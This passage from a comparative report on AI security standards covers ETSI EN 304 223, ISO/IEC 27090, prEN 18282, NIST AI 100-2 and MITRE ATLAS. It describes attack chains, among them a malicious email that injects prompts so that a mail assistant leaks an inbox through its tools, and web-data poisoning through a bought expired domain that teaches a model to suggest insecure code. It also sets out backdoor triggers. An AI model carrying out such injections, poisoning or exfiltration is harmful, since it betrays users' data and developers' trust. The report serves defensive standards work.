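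EN 304 223 does not list ISO/IEC 27090. SC 27 had not published that standard when ETSI adopted its own, but the draft had been on sale since April 2025 and ETSI could have listed it. The two standards are linked indirectly through the terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989. A note in ETSI's introduction matches its five phases to the life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989. ETSI's design and development phases share one stage, and its deployment, maintenance and end-of-life phases correspond to one each. ISO/IEC 27090 also draws on ISO/IEC 22989, so a company could probably use the life-cycle stages in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 to find the attacks relevant to each ETSI phase, but it would have to build the mapping itself.

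Some of the references were already out of date when the standard was adopted. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2, which NIST had replaced nine months before the adoption. It also lists both the final version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a 2022 draft. Under ETSI's rules, a dated reference applies only to the edition named, and an undated one to the latest version. The reference to the AI Exchange is undated, so it will stay current without any action by ETSI, but OWASP can change the text at any time.

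### Links between ETSI and SC 27

ETSI lists two formal liaisons with SC 27, but neither entry mentions the Securing AI committee. ETSI (2025) records a category A liaison with the whole subcommittee, based on a 2015 agreement, and names ETSI's committees for cybersecurity and for electronic signatures as the groups concerned. ETSI (2026) still lists an older agreement, a category C liaison between an ETSI group on information security indicators and SC 27's Working Group 4, which later wrote ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes the cooperation with ETSI as covering cryptography, security services and controls, and does not mention AI.

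The ETSI committee that wrote Europe's baseline for AI security has no recorded liaison of its own with SC 27, while OWASP has a direct seat in the working group for ISO/IEC 27090. The ETSI committee may still receive SC 27's drafts through ETSI's general liaison, and some experts may belong to both committees.

### The AI Act relies on a different standard

Although EN 304 223 is a European Standard, following it does not mean that a company has met the security requirements of the EU AI Act. The Act gives a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards, which the European Commission has requested, checked against the law and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard can expect regulators to treat it as meeting the corresponding requirements unless they have evidence to the contrary.

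EN 304 223 has no such status. The Commission asked two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI's text cites the Act only as an informative reference to explain roles, for instance that a developer can be what the Act calls a provider. A company could still show regulators its work under EN 304 223 as evidence of good practice, but it would have to make its own case that this work satisfies the law.

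The standard intended for that purpose is prEN 18282 (the "pr" marks it as a draft). Working Group 5 of JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote it and also worked with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the standard is meant to support Article 15(5) of the Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. An annex shows how the standard's clauses relate to the Act.

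The draft, prEN 18282, has more than 50 pages. Much of ETSI's EN 304 223 concerns how organisations behave, such as whether they train their staff and keep inventories, while the main part of prEN 18282 covers one type of attack or weakness at a time: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Later clauses require testing and acceptance criteria. Threats specific to generative AI get about a page, which seems short, although the draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

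The draft takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from SC 27's 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090. OWASP's claim to have contributed 50 pages should be treated with the same caution here as with ISO's standard, since 50 pages would be nearly the whole document.

Work on prEN 18282 started in October 2024. CEN-CENELEC was due to release the draft for public enquiry in August 2025 but did so only on 7 May 2026. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gave the German public until 15 July to comment on the draft, which cost at least €149.80. The catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

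The Commission would then have to review the standard before citing it. So far it has cited one standard under the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed that standard as published in July 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. If prEN 18282 stays on schedule and its review takes about as long, companies could have a harmonised security standard by mid-2027.

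That would be in time only because the EU has moved the deadline. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), CEN and CENELEC missed their April and August 2025 target dates for the standards, and the lack of standards was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

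To make up time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, the committee addresses enquiry comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a mistake found by someone who bought the draft could still be published.

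Access to the process has also drawn official criticism. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

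## NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS

NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks and defines the terms for them, while MITRE ATLAS records the steps that attackers take. Six named authors wrote the current edition of the NIST document, and MITRE publishes ATLAS under its own name. Both are American documents on which national bodies had no vote, and both are free to read.

### How NIST classifies an attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, start by dividing AI systems into two types. Predictive AI sorts or scores its inputs, as a spam filter does, and generative AI produces text, images or other content. The authors then place each attack by its stage in the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The seller who floods a shopping site with fake reviews and the email that hijacks a mail assistant would come out roughly like this:

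| Dimension | Fake reviews | Malicious email |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive | Generative |
| Life-cycle stage | Training | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Integrity violation: the model favours the seller's goods | Privacy compromise: the assistant gives away the inbox |
| Capability | Training data control | Resource control, meaning that the attacker can change something the model will read |
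| Knowledge | Black-box | Black-box |
| Numbered class | Targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024 | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 |

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and uses it as any customer would. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

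The attacker's capabilities are probably the most useful dimension for a defender, because they show what access to take away. The shop could accept reviews only from people who bought the product, which would make it more expensive to control the training data. The owner of the mail assistant cannot stop strangers from sending email, so the owner has to limit what the assistant can do after reading it.

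The index in NIST AI 100-2 lists 23 numbered classes of attack under five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. Misuse applies only to generative AI and covers attempts to get around a developer's restrictions, such as those on harmful answers. A class can appear under several headings, and prompt injection appears under four. Unlike OWASP's numbers, NIST's do not depend on a ranking, so they suit contracts and test reports better. However, in June 2025 NIST noted an error on the index's first page and left the correction to a later revision.

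NIST AI 100-2 uses some names that will confuse readers who come from ISO/IEC 27090. It calls model theft "model extraction" and lists it under privacy, because researchers in its field use "privacy" for a company's secrets as well as for personal data. Most security specialists would say "confidentiality", as the European draft prEN 18282 does. The index has no entry for model inversion, and the nearest is "reconstruction".

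### Voluntary terms and unproven defences

NIST AI 100-2 is intended to "inform other standards and future practice guides" by giving them a common language, but it does not name those standards. The other documents compared here make little formal use of its taxonomy. ETSI cites an old edition under one of its 13 principles, and OWASP left the taxonomy out of the mappings in its 2026 list.

Use of NIST AI 100-2 is voluntary, and a footnote states that it creates no legal requirement or legal defence. It is therefore no more binding than ISO/IEC 27090. It also does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

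NIST AI 100-2 covers attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data. It leaves conventional attacks, such as a break-in at the company that hosts a model, to older taxonomies. Its scope is narrower in this respect than that of ISO/IEC 27090, whose Annex B includes AI-specific versions of such attacks. Like SC 27, NIST excludes failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

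NIST AI 100-2 is blunter about defences than standards usually are. Cryptographers can prove that some of their algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and new attacks may defeat them. For example, some techniques for removing poisoned samples from training data worked on image recognition but failed on malware detection. Defences against evasion tend to make the model less accurate and increase the computation needed to train it.

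An engineer who has to build a defence will get more from NIST AI 100-2 than from ISO's coverage, which gives each threat about a page. NIST AI 100-2 has 60 pages of main text and more than 440 references, many of them to academic papers, so the engineer can trace a defence back to the experiment that tested it. A manager who wants to know what to do first will find it harder to use.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If that is the right approach, securing a system before release is not enough. ETSI's baseline looks weak on this point because it only recommends analysing logs for attacks.

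### A new edition with a new vocabulary

NIST published the first public draft of AI 100-2 on 8 March 2023, and comments closed on 30 September (Mitchell, 2023, *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’*). The first final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), followed in January 2024. NIST replaced it in March 2025 with an edition that updated and restructured the generative AI section.

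A third edition is now in draft under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) dates the draft to 9 November 2026 and lists five authors, all of whom worked on the 2025 edition. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

Anyone can email comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, without joining a committee or paying a fee. US freedom of information law may also let outsiders see the comments, if NIST keeps the policy printed in the 2025 edition. In these respects the process is more open than SC 27's. But the authors decide what to change, and the public has less than six weeks to comment, compared with almost seven months in 2023.

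The draft no longer refers to "AI systems". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. That word usually means a hypothetical intelligence beyond human ability, whereas NIST's taxonomy has always covered systems as modest as spam filters. The change is awkward for a document meant to supply a common language, because ISO, ETSI, OWASP and MITRE all write "AI", and ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms for it. Readers can easily substitute one term for the other, but people who search for or map the terms will have to allow for both.

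NIST's more practical guidance is also unfinished. The Cyber AI Profile, since renamed the Cyber SI Profile, applies NIST's framework for managing cyber risk to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI, and so includes two subjects that IsecT criticised ISO/IEC 27090 for omitting. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, closed comments on 30 January 2026, and held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but its *Cyber SI Profile* page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), two of whom work for MITRE, still listed the profile as a draft in August in *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*. In a related project, NIST is writing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI systems.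 It scheduled an update on them for a workshop in January 2026. NIST is also considering new guidance on incidents. Its report on a May 2026 workshop, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced, covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks.

### ATLAS follows the attacker

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its knowledge base of attacks on conventional IT. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as gaining access or taking data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. ATLAS also lists mitigations. Each case study describes an incident or a research exercise as a series of techniques.

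An attack like the one on the mail assistant fits several of OWASP's headings at once, but in ATLAS it would be a chain of steps. The attacker injects a prompt through the email, the assistant uses its tools to search the inbox, and the data leaves through what MITRE calls "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". A defender can try to break the chain at any of these steps.

ATLAS also includes conventional attack steps that NIST's taxonomy leaves out. When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK.

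Many attacks on AI have only ever taken place in a laboratory, so ATLAS grades each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three grades:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic or research setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a security team has made it work in an exercise or on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

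Users can filter the techniques by grade. A bank with a small security team might reasonably start with the realized ones. But the grade doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. A single known incident is enough for the top grade, and a technique that victims rarely notice, such as careful data poisoning, may stay in a lower grade for longer than it should.

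### The pace of ATLAS

| Release | Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | June 2021 | 30 | 17 | not listed | 13 |
| 5.0.0 | September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 | November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

The figures for 5.1.0 come from MITRE's change log, as quoted in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. The number of ATLAS techniques slightly more than doubled in the first four years and then grew by 27% in about two months. MITRE was adding entries for agents, and some of them draw fine distinctions, such as separate sub-techniques for corrupting an agent's long-term memory and a single conversation. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attackers became that much more inventive in the autumn of 2025. ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK, the framework it is modeled on. The part of ATT&CK that covers company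 networks has 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. They credit Secure AI, a project that began in 2024, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. SC 27's shortest track for a standard takes 18 months, enough time for 18 ATLAS releases. The faster pace makes more work for users, because a company that has mapped its defences to ATLAS must keep checking whether the entries have changed.

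MITRE can also respond to particular incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced a report on 9 February about incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers relied on. Blocking these should stop more attacks than blocking techniques that attackers can easily replace. None of the other bodies' main documents is designed for this kind of work, though OWASP could quickly add an incident to the AI Exchange.

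Anyone can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies for ATLAS. The September 2025 release included a case study from a user and a set of agent techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. Secure AI draws on the members of a MITRE research centre, and Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks, but no standards body. They mention new workflows for proposing entries but do not say who approves the entries. MITRE issues the releases and holds the copyright, so its staff presumably decide. Cunningham, Dotter and Sundar do not mention any link with SC 27.

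### Poisoned web data in five documents

Suppose a developer trains a language model on web pages from a published list of addresses. The owner of one listed site later gives up its domain, and a stranger buys it and replaces the pages. The developer downloads the new pages with the rest, and the model learns from them to suggest insecure code. NIST AI 100-2 describes both this way of tampering with training data and this kind of result. All five documents cover the problem, but they help the developer in different ways.

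| Document | Entry | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Data poisoning, NISTAML.013 | A definition, with research on variants and defences |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data | Attackers' observed or demonstrated behaviour, with a maturity grade |
| OWASP's 2026 LLM list | LLM05, data and model poisoning | A rank, fifth of ten |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Provisions 5.2.4-2 and 5.2.4-2.1 | A duty to document the data's origin, and a recommendation on what to record |
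| ISO/IEC 27090 | Data poisoning | About a page of advice on consequences, detection and mitigation |

OWASP's ranking could help the developer argue for time and money, but it is of little use in judging the risk to this particular model. A model trained on scraped pages is more exposed to the attack than one trained on a company's own records, but the list ranks the attack fifth for both. ATLAS can show whether anyone has carried out such an attack outside a laboratory, and what the attacker did before and after it.

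For prevention, NIST AI 100-2 suggests that whoever publishes the list of pages also publish a hash of each page's content, so that the developer can detect whether the stranger has replaced the pages. ETSI requires hashes for model components that a developer releases, and NIST applies the same idea to training data. Hashing works best for data that should not change. Legitimate edits to a news site would also change the hashes, so the developer would have to discard a good deal of harmless text or check it some other way.

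ETSI's two provisions help once somebody has discovered the poisoning. A developer who has followed both can find out whether the model learned from the stranger's pages or the original ones. A developer who records only the list's name, and not the time of collection, could arguably meet the requirement and still be unable to tell. The recommendation to record the time is therefore more useful in this case, but an assessor cannot insist on it.

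The documents also differ in what "data poisoning" covers. In NIST's section on predictive AI, NISTAML.013 means availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything until it is useless. Poisoning with a narrower aim has other numbers, including NISTAML.024 for targeted attacks and NISTAML.023 for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. For generative AI, the index lists NISTAML.013 under integrity as well as availability, so the same number has a broader meaning. OWASP combines tampering with data and tampering with models in one entry, which includes attacks that NIST divides among eight classes. ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 separate data poisoning from model poisoning but do not appear to divide them as finely as NIST does.

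These differences affect which defence a developer chooses. Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary accuracy tests because it makes the whole model worse. Targeted poisoning changes only a few answers and can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. NIST AI 100-2 calls it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A developer who looked up "data poisoning" in the index and read only the section for NISTAML.013 could conclude that accuracy tests were enough, and would probably miss the insecure code.

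The developer could learn about this from a good mapping. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including some from NIST, ISO and ATLAS. But OWASP last updated the crosswalk's page on 2 September 2026, six weeks before ISO published 27090, so the developer will probably have to match the published standard's terms by hand.
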